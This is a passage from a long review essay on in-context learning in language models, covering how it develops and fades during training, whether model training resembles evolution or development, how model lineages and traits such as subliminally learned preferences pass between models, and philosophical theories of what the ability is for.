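Language models can both learn in context and recall what they stored during training, but these networks acquired one ability at the expense of the other. Chan and colleagues got both by making some characters much more common than others. They set the probability of the character with frequency rank x in proportion to 1/x^α. With α = 0, all characters are equally common, and the networks learned only in context. With α = 1, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the first, and the networks stored the labels of the ten most common characters but could still learn new characters from context. At higher values of α, in-context learning declined. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow an exponent of about 1, which may be why language models have both abilities, but Chan and colleagues warn that the best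 value may depend on the training set-up.

In 2022, Chan and colleagues trained two kinds of recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, on the same data. Neither did better than chance at in-context learning. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, cite 2025 work by Tong and Pehlevan in which networks without attention learned regression in context much as transformers do. Attention is therefore not necessary for in-context learning in general, though it may have been for Chan and colleagues' task.

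### How many tasks are enough?

A network trained on many tasks might handle a new prompt by finding the most similar training task. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) looked for the point at which a network does more than this. They used regression because they could calculate exactly the predictions each strategy would produce.

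Take a simple version, in which each task is a line y = wx with some noise. Suppose that training contained only the slopes 1 and 3, and that the prompt gives the examples (1, 2.5) and (2, 5), which come from a new line of slope 2.5. The best predictor for the training tasks is a weighted average of the known slopes, where slope w has a weight proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − w xᵢ)² / 2σ²)

and σ² is the variance of the noise. With σ² = 0.25, the squared errors add up to 11.25 for slope 1 and 1.25 for slope 3. Slope 3 gets practically all the weight, so the predicted answer for the input 4 is 12. More examples from the new line will not improve this, because 2.5 is not on the list.

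Ridge regression, a standard method that allows for any slope but favours small ones, estimates

w = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / (Σᵢ xᵢ² + σ²) = 12.5 / 5.25 ≈ 2.38

and predicts about 9.5, where the true answer is 10. With more examples it gets closer. Ridge regression is the best predictor when slopes come from a bell-shaped distribution around 0 with a variance of 1. Raventós and colleagues drew their training tasks from a distribution of this kind, but with eight coefficients per task instead of one slope, and gave the network up to 16 examples in a prompt.

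Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the first predictor, doing very well on the old tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, their answers moved towards ridge regression. The experimenters also kept the number of tasks fixed and supplied more training sequences for each. This moved the networks towards memorising below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), and towards ridge regression above it, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

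The threshold depends on the set-up. In a smaller network, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. It roughly doubled when the number of coefficients per task rose from 8 to 16, and again from 16 to 32, which is a modest rise given how fast the space of possible tasks grows. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

These experiments show which training histories produce a network that can handle new tasks, but not how the trained network handles them. A network whose answers match ridge regression might compute them by repeated steps of gradient descent, as in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, or in some other way.

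### The ability can disappear

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for longer, up to 50 million steps in most experiments. Accuracy on the test for in-context learning rose and then fell, while in-weight learning slowly increased. This pattern, in which one learning strategy appears during training and another later replaces it, is called transience.

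In the earlier experiments, in-context learning faded somewhat when some of the training sequences were not bursty. That was less surprising, since a network cannot solve such sequences from context. In the new experiments, every sequence was bursty, so in-context learning was enough to solve the whole training task, but it still faded. The training loss fell throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the fading.

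More characters and wider networks, which use longer vectors, each gave in-context learning a higher peak and a slower decline. Extra layers had no consistent effect. A moderate skew in the frequencies (α = 1) delayed both the peak and the decline, but with α = 2, in-context learning never appeared.

The best remedy was L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. At moderate strengths it seemed to stop the decline for as long as training ran. It also worked when applied only to the feed-forward networks within the layers, but not when applied only to attention. Other research had located stored facts mainly in those networks, so Singh and colleagues suspected that in-context learning fades because it competes for space with the circuits that store labels.

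### What replaces in-context learning

Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that in-context learning was replaced by a hybrid strategy, in which the network uses associations stored in its weights to choose among the labels in the context. They call this context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). They used a two-layer attention-only transformer, 12,800 characters, and contexts of two labelled images. Late in training, when the right label was absent from the context, the network produced it only 0.08% of the time. When the right label was present but attached to the wrong image, the network favoured it over the other label 98.7% of the time.

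Another test distinguished the two strategies by swapping labels in the context. For example, if training always paired character X with label 24 and character Y with label 25, the context would pair X with 25 and Y with 24. Asked about X, a network that learns in context answers 25, and a network that uses CIWL answers 24. Early in training, the answers followed the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, and the balance shifted until the answers followed the pairing from training.

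The two strategies share the network's second layer. In-context learning uses the two-step arrangement from the veltch prompt, in which first-layer heads attend from each label to the image before it. During the transition, these heads shift to attending from each label to itself. The second layer then matches the new image with the label it had in training.

Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining weights from different checkpoints. When they put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, the behaviour barely changed, except at the very start of training. When they fixed the first layer at a checkpoint and used later versions of the second layer, the behaviour stopped changing. The second-layer induction heads therefore outlast the in-context learning they once supported, so finding such heads does not prove that a network learns in context.

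The sharing also helps to explain why in-context learning appears at all if something else will replace it. CIWL develops more slowly, but for part of training it builds a second layer that in-context learning can use. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network made very slow progress, but it learned quickly when the experimenters gave it the second layer of a network that had already switched to CIWL. That layer might have kept some trace of the network's earlier in-context phase, so they trained another network on data that only CIWL could solve and took its second layer at various points in training. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences let in-context learning form, while earlier and later ones did not.

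They summarised the interaction in a small mathematical model:

L = (‖a\*b\*c\* − abc‖² + μ) × ‖d\*b\*c\* − dbc‖² + α‖ad‖²

Each letter is a list of numbers that training adjusts, and the starred letters are the correct values. Letters written side by side stand for all the products of their entries. In-context learning requires a, b and c to be correct, and CIWL requires d, b and c, so b and c represent the shared second layer. The last term penalises having both a and d. The list d is eight times as long as a, so it takes longer to learn.

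In simulations, a formed first and the loss dropped. But with μ = 0.1, some loss remains even when a, b and c are exactly right, because the first bracket then equals μ instead of 0. As d slowly formed, it removed the remaining loss, and the last term drove a back to 0. With μ = 0, whichever mechanism formed first could remove the whole loss, so a stayed.

Singh and colleagues therefore tried removing what made in-context learning slightly inferior in the real network. The image in the context and the image to be labelled had been different drawings of the same character, which makes matching harder. When they used the identical drawing in both places, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of decline in the larger 12-layer networks over the period they tested. In-context learning therefore does not inevitably disappear with long training, even when the data permit both strategies.

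Claims about the final result of training need some caution, though. When the experimenters added the usual small networks to the two-layer model, in-context learning in one setting faded and then came back.

### Competition or unfinished learning

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, had already described transience as competition between algorithms, using a different task. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by 4 to 2,048 Markov chains. Gibson and colleagues later traced separate circuits for counting and recognition in the same kind of task.

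Park and colleagues defined four predictors of the next state. Each counts either single states or pairs of successive states. It then either uses the counts directly or uses them to estimate which training chains the sequence resembles and applies the stored probabilities of those chains. At each checkpoint, they fitted a mixture of the four, with weights summing to one, to the network's predictions, and the fits were almost perfect.

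With 64 training chains, the network first counted single states and then switched to counting pairs, which also works for new chains. After about 1,000 steps, it began shifting towards recognising the training chains. Recognition predicts those chains better, so training keeps favouring it even as performance on new chains gets worse. Park and colleagues calculated the mixtures from the training chains only, yet these correctly predicted how the error on new chains would fall and then rise.

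A mixture can match the network's outputs without corresponding to separate parts inside it. Park and colleagues had some preliminary evidence for separate parts. They could reconstruct the training chains' probabilities from the network's internal units after it returned to recognition, but not while it was counting pairs. Gibson and colleagues' circuits are better evidence, at least for the distinction between counting and recognition. Wurgaft and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), also treat transience as a changing mixture, as part of a rational account that belongs under function.

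The effect of network size is less clear. When Park and colleagues made their network four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many training chains before it counted pairs, presumably because a wider network memorises chains sooner. But in Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments, wider networks kept in-context learning for longer. Extra width may both speed up memorising and reduce competition for space, and which effect is larger seems to depend on the task.

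Turnbull and Simon question whether transience requires competing circuits. They studied kernel regression, which cannot develop circuits because its features are fixed in advance and training only decides how much each one counts. On a version of Raventós and colleagues' problem with 16 training tasks, its error on new tasks still fell and then rose as training data increased.

Their explanation is that the system learns simple parts of the memorising solution before complicated ones, so it generalises to new tasks only while it has not finished memorising the training tasks. It first learns the average of the training tasks. It then learns terms that depend on how the tasks are spread around that average, and at this stage its answers are close to those of ridge regression. Finally, it learns more complicated terms, which depend on finer details of the particular set of tasks and pull its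 answers towards the nearest training task.

This shows that transience can occur without competing circuits, but it does not rule out competition in the networks of Singh and colleagues, where exchanging the weights of particular layers revealed which part of the circuit changed. Both accounts could be right, about different systems or even the same one, since a network that learns simple functions first still needs some mechanism to implement them.

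The theory is harder to reconcile with Raventós and colleagues' threshold. To check whether their networks were undertrained, they trained small ones for four times as long, and the threshold did not change. That may not be long enough to settle the matter. Turnbull and Simon calculate learning curves for up to 10¹² training samples, though they could check them by experiment only up to 50,000. They also report that removing the finer statistical details from the training tasks, without changing the number of tasks, makes transformers memorise much later. If this holds up, the number of tasks matters mainly because a larger random set is more like the full distribution.

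### Evidence from large language models

Researchers have confirmed only part of this picture in language models. The best-supported part is the early formation of induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues originally observed it in language models. But *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) states that it is still unclear when and why these heads form during training on natural text.

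Some evidence also suggests that one mechanism grows out of another. Yin and Steinhardt tracked attention heads during language model training and found that many of the heads that later carry function vectors start out as induction heads. They speculate that induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn. This resembles the reuse of parts in Singh and colleagues' two-layer network, but in the language models the later mechanism supports learning from examples instead of replacing it. The evidence is a sequence of events, so it does not show that the first stage is necessary for the second.

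The evidence for bursts and rare items is less direct. Natural language has the properties that mattered in Chan and colleagues' experiments, but they trained on labelled images and did not test whether removing those properties from a large body of text would eliminate in-context learning. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. If a training set mixes sources with different statistics, and each document comes from one source, the start of a document contains information about the rest. A model that learns to predict such text well must therefore adapt to its context. This explains why predictions improve as a model reads further into a familiar kind of text, but it explains less well how a model learns an arbitrary new pairing, which Chan and colleagues tested.

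Raventós and colleagues' threshold has no direct counterpart in language models, because there is no agreed way to divide text into tasks and count them. It is also hard, as they point out, to say how much the tasks in people's prompts differ from those in the training text.

Transience remains unconfirmed in large language models. Singh and colleagues, who noted this gap in 2023, suggested that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of natural language might delay it. In their closest test, they replaced the images with token vectors from Meta's LLaMA models. In-context learning still faded, but these were small networks learning to label items, not language models. The finished language models that Todd and colleagues and Yin and Steinhardt examined could all learn tasks from examples, so they had not lost the ability by the end of training. It could still have declined from an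 earlier peak, which only tests across checkpoints would reveal. Those tests would also need to swap familiar labels, because a model can score well on ordinary examples merely by recognising a known task.

Researchers know even less about the later stages of training. Developers now commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the software adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, find that the success of reinforcement learning depends on whether the model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) explains how reinforcement learning can make a model more confident in its outputs. Neither study measured in-context learning, but the first gives some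 reason to expect that reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens the model's existing ways of using context and seldom creates new ones. A direct test would compare how often a model follows swapped labels in its prompt before and after reinforcement learning.

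## Phylogeny: what counts as a model's evolutionary history

The phylogeny of a sparrow's song is the song's evolutionary history among the sparrow's ancestors. We have to decide what a model's ancestors are before we can ask about the phylogeny of in-context learning, and researchers have given two incompatible answers.

One answer is that training counts as development. The individual is a network, its life begins with random weights, and its ancestors are the earlier models, architectures and datasets that its makers drew on. GPT-3's ancestry would then include GPT-2, whose design it largely reused, and the original transformer of 2017. He et al. also classify training as development.

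The other answer treats training as evolution and the context as the lifetime. Training shaped the model's weights over many documents, just as evolution shaped an animal's genes over many generations. The weights stay the same while the model reads a prompt, as genes do while an animal learns. On this view, the individual is an instance of the model, whose life begins with an empty context and ends with the conversation.

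### Loops within loops

In OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, Brown and colleagues describe two nested loops. In the outer loop, gradient descent adjusts the weights over all the training text. In the inner loop, which they call in-context learning, the model adapts to a task within a single sequence. Engineers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, because the outer loop improves the learning in the inner one. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task in the inner loop or recognises one from training.

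Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, describes two kinds of meta-learning system that correspond to different biological processes. In the first kind, the network keeps what it learns during an episode in its temporary activity, while the outer loop changes the connections. This resembles a brain that holds something in mind briefly and whose synapses change slowly over a lifetime. In the second kind, the network stores what it learns in the connections, and the outer loop sets the innate structure and the rules by which connections change. The outer loop resembles evolution only in this second kind. A transformer keeps what it takes from the context in activations, so by this test its training corresponds to learning over a lifetime.

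Miconi combined both arrangements in an experiment with three loops. His networks had 70 neurons and answered questions about pairs of binary signals. In the innermost loop, a network received two signals in succession, held them in its activity and gave a response. In the middle loop, it did 400 trials of one task, and a reward signal after each trial changed its connections. In the outermost loop, a procedure modelled on evolution adjusted the starting connections, and how changeable each one was, over 1,000 generations of 500 networks. The evolved networks could then learn to report whether the two signals were the same, a task that was absent from their evolution.

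Without changeable connections, the networks failed even on an easier new task, and doubling the number of neurons did not help. When Miconi replaced evolution with one very long life of 1,000 successive tasks, performance on the new task stayed at chance.

He notes that the model still lacks a loop, because each network handled a single task and then started afresh, whereas an animal carries knowledge from one task to the next. His classification therefore has four rows, and the experiment used three of them.

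| Loop | What it repeats over | What it learns | Where it stores the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode | Time steps | The facts of this episode | Temporary activity |
| Task | Episodes | The structure of the task | Changeable connections, with temporary activity |
| Lifetime experience (missing) | Tasks | Knowledge that carries over between tasks | Changeable connections |
| Evolution | Lifetimes | The ability to learn tasks | Genome: starting connections and their changeability |

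Training a language model matches the missing row in that it covers many tasks and stores what the model learns in its connections. But training also produces the ability to learn tasks from a prompt, which in Miconi's table is the product of evolution. As Miconi puts it, "one level's innateness is another level's learning". Training therefore matches both levels, which explains why each analogy seems right to the people who hold it.

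The context also has two roles. In the veltch prompt, the model has to learn from it both the task (give the colour that goes with the word) and the facts (veltch is blue). Miconi's networks used separate loops for these, while a transformer handles both in its activations.

The choice between the analogies matters to people who use human evolution to forecast AI development. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that AI abilities might suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities had. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, had argued in a 2021 post that evolution is a poor analogy for how people will build human-level AI. In his view, training corresponds to learning within a lifetime, because programmers write the learning algorithm themselves, whereas evolution had to find the brain's.

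Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, replied to Soares in 2023 with a related argument. Natural selection could adjust only the genome, which sets up an animal's learning but does not contain what the animal learns. Pope argued that the leap happened because human culture began to accumulate this knowledge, most of which had previously been lost at death. Gradient descent adjusts the trained network directly and keeps the result, so he saw no reason to expect a similar leap from AI training. In a 2025 review of the debate, Byrnes still thought human evolution a poor analogy and agreed with Pope that training is more like a lifetime. But he took the prospect of abrupt gains more seriously than Pope did, because future systems might learn autonomously.

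### What evolution requires

These comparisons concern what each process learns and where it stores the result. Evolution by natural selection also requires a population whose members vary, offspring that inherit some of the variation, and some variants that leave more offspring than others.

A single training run trains one network, not a population. The network leaves no offspring, and each update changes its weights slightly. Successive checkpoints are stages of that one network, much as a nestling and an adult are stages of one bird.

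Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, see a striking analogy between machine learning and the Modern Synthesis, the theory of evolution that combines Darwinian selection with genetics. Gradient descent moves a network's weights down a landscape of error, which they compare to a simple fitness landscape, where a population climbs towards traits that favour survival and reproduction. Both processes are slow and gradual. But Erden and Faltings also note that the Modern Synthesis treats evolution as a statistical property of populations, not of individual organisms. The analogy fails here because training averages the error over many examples, which do not reproduce as members of a population do.

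The similarity in direction can be exact, as Miconi's evolutionary procedure shows. Suppose that the loss is (w − 3)² and the current weight is 1. The procedure makes mutated copies in pairs, for example with weights of 1.1 and 0.9, which have losses of 3.61 and 4.41. It multiplies each mutation by the resulting loss and adds up the products:

0.1 × 3.61 − 0.1 × 4.41 = −0.08.

If we divide by the sum of the squared mutations, 0.02, we get −4. The derivative of the loss, 2(w − 3), is also −4 when w = 1. With the same step size, the evolutionary procedure and gradient descent would therefore increase the weight by the same amount.

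The evolutionary procedure arrives at the number by creating variants and testing them, whereas gradient descent calculates the slope without creating any. Miconi's procedure is itself an odd kind of evolution, because no mutated copy survives. Instead, all 500 contribute to a single successor, in proportion to their losses. So a process can have variation and selection, and improve in the same direction as gradient descent, without much resemblance to animal reproduction. This doesn't settle whether gradient descent can still give a trait a function.

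Variation and selection inside an individual do not amount to the evolution of a species, so the competing circuits that Singh and colleagues described inside a network do not support the evolutionary reading, even if they are treated as a population. Biologists classify the formation of the nervous system as development, although Erden and Faltings describe local variation and selection as fundamental to it.

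A set of models is a better candidate for a population. Developers train many networks with different settings, discard most of them, and build on the ones that work, so the networks vary and some have descendants. This supports the view that training is development and that evolution happens between models.

### Family trees

A model's ancestry is often public. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, developers can record which existing model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models there and drew their family trees. A child may be a fine-tuned version of its parent, a quantised version (with the weights stored less precisely), or an adapter (a small set of extra weights added to the parent).

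IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 children, five were fine-tuned versions and the rest were quantised. Only two, both fine-tuned, had children of their own, and one had many more than the other. This family tree shows inheritance, variation and very unequal reproduction.

Laufer and colleagues then tested whether related models resemble each other. They treated each model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and type of task, as its DNA, and compared the terms used. Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation would not produce.

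For example, if a parent has 100 traits and each of its two children changes 10 at random, each child shares 90 traits with the parent. The children share only about 81 with each other, because they have mostly changed different traits. If both children instead make the same 10 changes, they share all 100 traits with each other but only 90 with the parent. The observed pattern therefore suggests that different developers tend to change the same traits in the same direction.

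The records of individual traits are consistent with this. About 15% of fine-tuned and other derived models listed a different licence from their parent, mostly changing from a restrictive licence to a more permissive one. Language support tended to narrow from many languages to English. A derived model's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

This is good evidence about how developers describe their models, but weak evidence about how the models behave. A developer can change a model's licence without changing its weights. Some of the resemblance between siblings may also come from the software that fills in the records, since about 30% of derived models had documentation labelled as automatically generated. Laufer and colleagues recognise that the weights, which they did not analyse, might contain further information.

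The family trees also omit most cases in which people would ordinarily say that one model succeeded another. Companies often train a new model from random weights, using an improved design and a larger dataset, so it inherits ideas and data from its predecessor but no weights. Laufer and colleagues even put two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 in separate families, because each is recorded as a base model.

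The evolution of models differs from that of sparrows in two further ways. Developers choose the parent model, and they also design the change. A pigeon breeder chooses which birds reproduce but has to wait for useful mutations. Variation in models therefore depends partly on what developers and customers want. This is consistent with the list of requirements, but it means that the history of a model's traits includes people's reasons for introducing them.

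Models also inherit what their parents learned. A young sparrow has to hear its song to learn it, but a fine-tuned model starts with its parent's trained weights. The base model's training therefore counts as ontogeny when we explain that model's behaviour, and as ancestral history when we explain the behaviour of a model fine-tuned from it. This explains part of the disagreement, though it does not make gradient descent a form of natural selection.

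Some models have several parents, because developers can merge the weights of two or more networks. Laufer and colleagues liken this to sexual reproduction. They found merges much rarer than other kinds of descent and left them out of their comparison of relatives.

### Reconstructing descent from behaviour

When developers keep a model's origins secret, its outputs may still give some evidence of them. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method that geneticists use to compare populations, which records how often each variant of a gene occurs in each population. It treats models as populations, prompts as genes, and the possible continuations of a prompt as the variants of a gene.

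They took prompts from mathematics and coding datasets and ran each one many times. Since different models divide text into tokens differently, they compared the first four characters of each continuation. If P₁(a|g) is the proportion of runs in which model 1 continues prompt g with a, the similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²),

where each sum covers all prompts and continuations. The distance between the models is −ln S.

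Suppose a prompt has two possible continuations, and model 1 produces the first 80% of the time while model 2 produces it 60% of the time. Their similarity is 0.56 / √(0.68 × 0.52), or about 0.94, and their distance is about 0.06. A third model that produces the first continuation only 10% of the time has a similarity to model 1 of about 0.35 and a distance of about 1.06. With 128 prompts and 32 runs of each, the method needs 4,096 short queries per model.

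Yax and colleagues tested the method on nine models from the Mistral family, whose developers had disclosed the models' origins. They gave it only the five models at the tips of the tree. It recovered the correct branching with both the mathematics and the coding prompts, but with the coding prompts it put the root in the wrong place. When they applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models, it largely grouped them by family.

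Models can behave alike without sharing a line of descent, though. Pythia, Meta's OPT and one of the Falcon models ended up close together, which Yax and colleagues attribute to training data, since each model had trained on some version of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Biologists face the same problem when unrelated species evolve similar traits in similar environments. Yax and colleagues therefore describe their trees as showing evolutionary history "or at least" similarity of training.

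Another difference from biology is that a model's ancestor may still be in use. The usual method assumes that common ancestors are extinct and places every species at the tip of a branch. It therefore puts Mistral 7B, the ancestor of several models in the study, at a tip beside its own descendants. The distances remain informative, but we can't read each fork as an event in the past.

### Traits that pass through data

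A model can also acquire a trait from another model without inheriting its weights. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an example, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student may then name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

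The effect originally seemed to require a common ancestor. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that Cloud and colleagues found a preference for owls passed between models derived from the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also argued theoretically that when models share their starting weights, a training step on the teacher's outputs tends to move the student in the teacher's direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. For example, students of an OLMo teacher that preferred cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

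Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a common ancestor helps subliminal learning but is not necessary for it. They used small models whose starting weights and training data they could match or vary. The table gives the share of students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did, and the typical size of the effect among them.

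| Relation of teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability of naming the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

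Transfer was far stronger within one model than between any two models. Shared starting weights had a less consistent effect. The effect was clear in Pythia, but among the OLMo models, transfer was somewhat more common between those that shared a training corpus than between those that shared starting weights.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. It also largely disappeared when the instructions at the start of the prompt differed between training and testing. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer in a small Pythia model when they updated all its weights, so the effect does not require LoRA.

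Abilities can pass this way too. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then fine-tuned a student from the same base on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. None of these experiments tested whether in-context learning can pass from model to model through data.

A tree of copied weights gives an incomplete account of where a model's traits came from, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. Two models may share a trait because one descends from the other, because one learned from the other's outputs, or because both learned from the same web pages. Bacteria present a similar difficulty, since they can take up genes from neighbours as well as inherit them from a parent cell.

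### Did in-context learning arise more than once?

Song learning probably evolved more than once among birds. We can similarly ask whether in-context learning is unique to transformers or also appears in other neural network architectures.

In-context learning is older than the transformer. Miconi cites work from 2001 by Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell among the systems in which a recurrent network stores what it learns during an episode in its activity, while a slower outer loop optimises that learning. Two groups used the same approach for reward-based tasks in 2016. The experimenters trained these networks specifically to learn in context, whereas GPT-3 acquired the ability from ordinary text.

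Later comparisons support this. Tong and Pehlevan got their regression results with multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks without attention. In 2024 Jongho Park and colleagues tested Mamba, a state-space model that compresses its earlier input into a fixed-size summary instead of storing keys and values for every token. It performed about as well as transformers on standard regression tasks, but worse on some that required retrieving particular items from the context. This is understandable, since a fixed-size summary cannot keep every detail of a long text.

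The data need not be human language either. In 2025, Breslow and colleagues gave pattern-completion problems to Evo 2, a model trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, and its accuracy improved as they added examples to the prompt. Evo 2 combines attention with other kinds of layers, so this result is better evidence about the role of data than of architecture.

The transformer design is therefore not necessary for in-context learning. Chan and colleagues' experiments show that it is not sufficient either. Favourable data are not enough on their own, since the recurrent networks in those experiments failed where transformers succeeded. Miconi's recurrent networks without changeable connections also failed at a task that required adaptation. In-context learning seems to arise when using context helps with the training data and the architecture makes this easy enough to learn.

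These systems may perform similarly but use different mechanisms. Birds and bats both fly, but their wings evolved separately and have different structures. A multilayer perceptron has no attention heads, so it cannot have the usual kind of induction head, even if it does well on regression. Even among transformers, Gibson and colleagues found two different circuits for predicting the same sequences. To decide whether two models share a mechanism by descent, researchers would need to compare their circuits as well as their accuracy.

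Whether a model inherits in-context learning depends on how it was made. Two transformers trained from different random weights may share a design, but neither inherits in-context learning from the other. Each acquires it during training, much as each young sparrow learns its song using a brain inherited from its ancestors. A model fine-tuned from Llama 2 inherits the ability itself, in weights copied from its parent, so the first question about its ontogeny is whether fine-tuning preserves that ability.

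## Function: what in-context learning is for

In-context learning is useful to people because they can give a model a new task without retraining it. This current utility cannot explain why GPT-3 had the ability, because GPT-3 had it before it had any customers. To explain the ability's origin, we need a selected effect, which is an effect that caused the ability to be selected. Philosophers disagree about which processes can produce selected effects, and gradient descent is a borderline case.

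### Utility, history and causal role

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Ruth Millikan later tied functions to a history of copying. On her view, the heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners leave offspring with hearts. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) defends theories of this kind partly because they separate functions from lucky accidents. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only breathing helps explain why people have noses. Such theories also allow for malfunction, because a broken arm keeps its history, and therefore its function, even when it can't lift anything.

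In 1975, Robert Cummins defined a part's function as its causal role, meaning what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it, regardless of the part's history. A causal role need not be a current utility, because the capacity need not benefit anyone. An induction head plays the same causal role whether it copies a useful label or a typing error.

The experiments on mechanism establish causal roles. Yin and Steinhardt found that accuracy fell when they disabled function-vector heads, which showed what those heads contribute to the model's answers but not why training had produced them. The difference is clear in the regression layers of von Oswald and colleagues, where the hand-built layer and the trained one have the same causal role and current utility, but the quality of earlier predictions shaped only the trained layer's weights.

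*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes the familiar objection that historical theories deny functions to a creature with no evolutionary past, however well its organs work. The hand-built layer is less troubling, since its designers intended it to do regression and Garson does not offer his theory as an account of artefacts. But designers' intentions do little to identify the functions of the circuits inside GPT-3, because nobody planned those circuits.

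### Whether gradient descent selects

Several philosophical papers treat training as a form of selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) proposes that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing the loss during training. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also holds that training selects a model's way of processing inputs, but doubts that predicting text gives it functions that concern the world beyond the text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who argues that learning from feedback is one of the processes that can determine what a behaviour is for.

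In Millikan's theory, however, selection requires copying, and nothing in a single training run reproduces. Garson drops this requirement. In his theory, a trait's function is the activity that caused its differential reproduction or retention in a population. Connections between brain cells do not reproduce, but some last longer than others because of what they do, and Garson holds that this is enough to give them functions. He says the same of trial and error. If an infant finds that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a quiet one, the tendency to cry piercingly outlasts the alternatives.

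Reinforcement learning fits this description fairly well, because it strengthens the tendencies behind highly rated answers and weakens others. Training on text fits less well, because gradient descent does not try out rival networks. The competition between circuits that Singh and colleagues found is a better candidate for differential retention, since one strategy displaced another even though both lowered the loss.

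Garson's theory requires a population, and it is not clear that two strategies in one network form one. The requirement is meant to exclude cases like rocks eroding on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks that their hardness has the function of resisting erosion. If the members of a population must affect one another's chances of lasting, circuits that share a layer qualify, unlike scattered rocks. Critics reply that defenders of the theory have yet to give a workable definition of "population".

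Wright's broader idea does not require a population, so it can also apply to gradient descent. Suppose a weight w has the loss (w − 3)²/2, and the developers add a penalty of 0.25w² to discourage large weights. Training stops changing the weight when (w − 3) + 0.5w = 0, which gives w = 2. If the data then change so that the weight no longer affects the predictions, only the penalty remains. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the weight by 0.95, and less than 1% of it is left after 100 steps. The weight had therefore stayed at 2 because it improved the predictions.

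Without the penalty, the useless weight would have stayed at 2 indefinitely. So a component's survival to the end of training is not enough to show that it has a selected effect. Researchers also need evidence that it lowered the loss at some stage and that this is why training built or kept it. Gradient descent produces selected effects in this broad sense, but not in Millikan's. Garson himself rejects theories in which feedback without selection is enough for a function.

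The response to a particular prompt raises a further difficulty. Training never paired veltch with blue, so the activations that store this pairing have no history of selection. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* discusses this problem of new traits and Millikan's notion of a derived function, using the example of a chameleon on a background that no chameleon has encountered before. The skin pattern is new, but it derives its function from the mechanism that produces it, which has the function of matching the skin to the background. Similarly, the stored pairing could derive a function from the circuit that training produced for making such pairings.

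### Stable tasks and reliable cues

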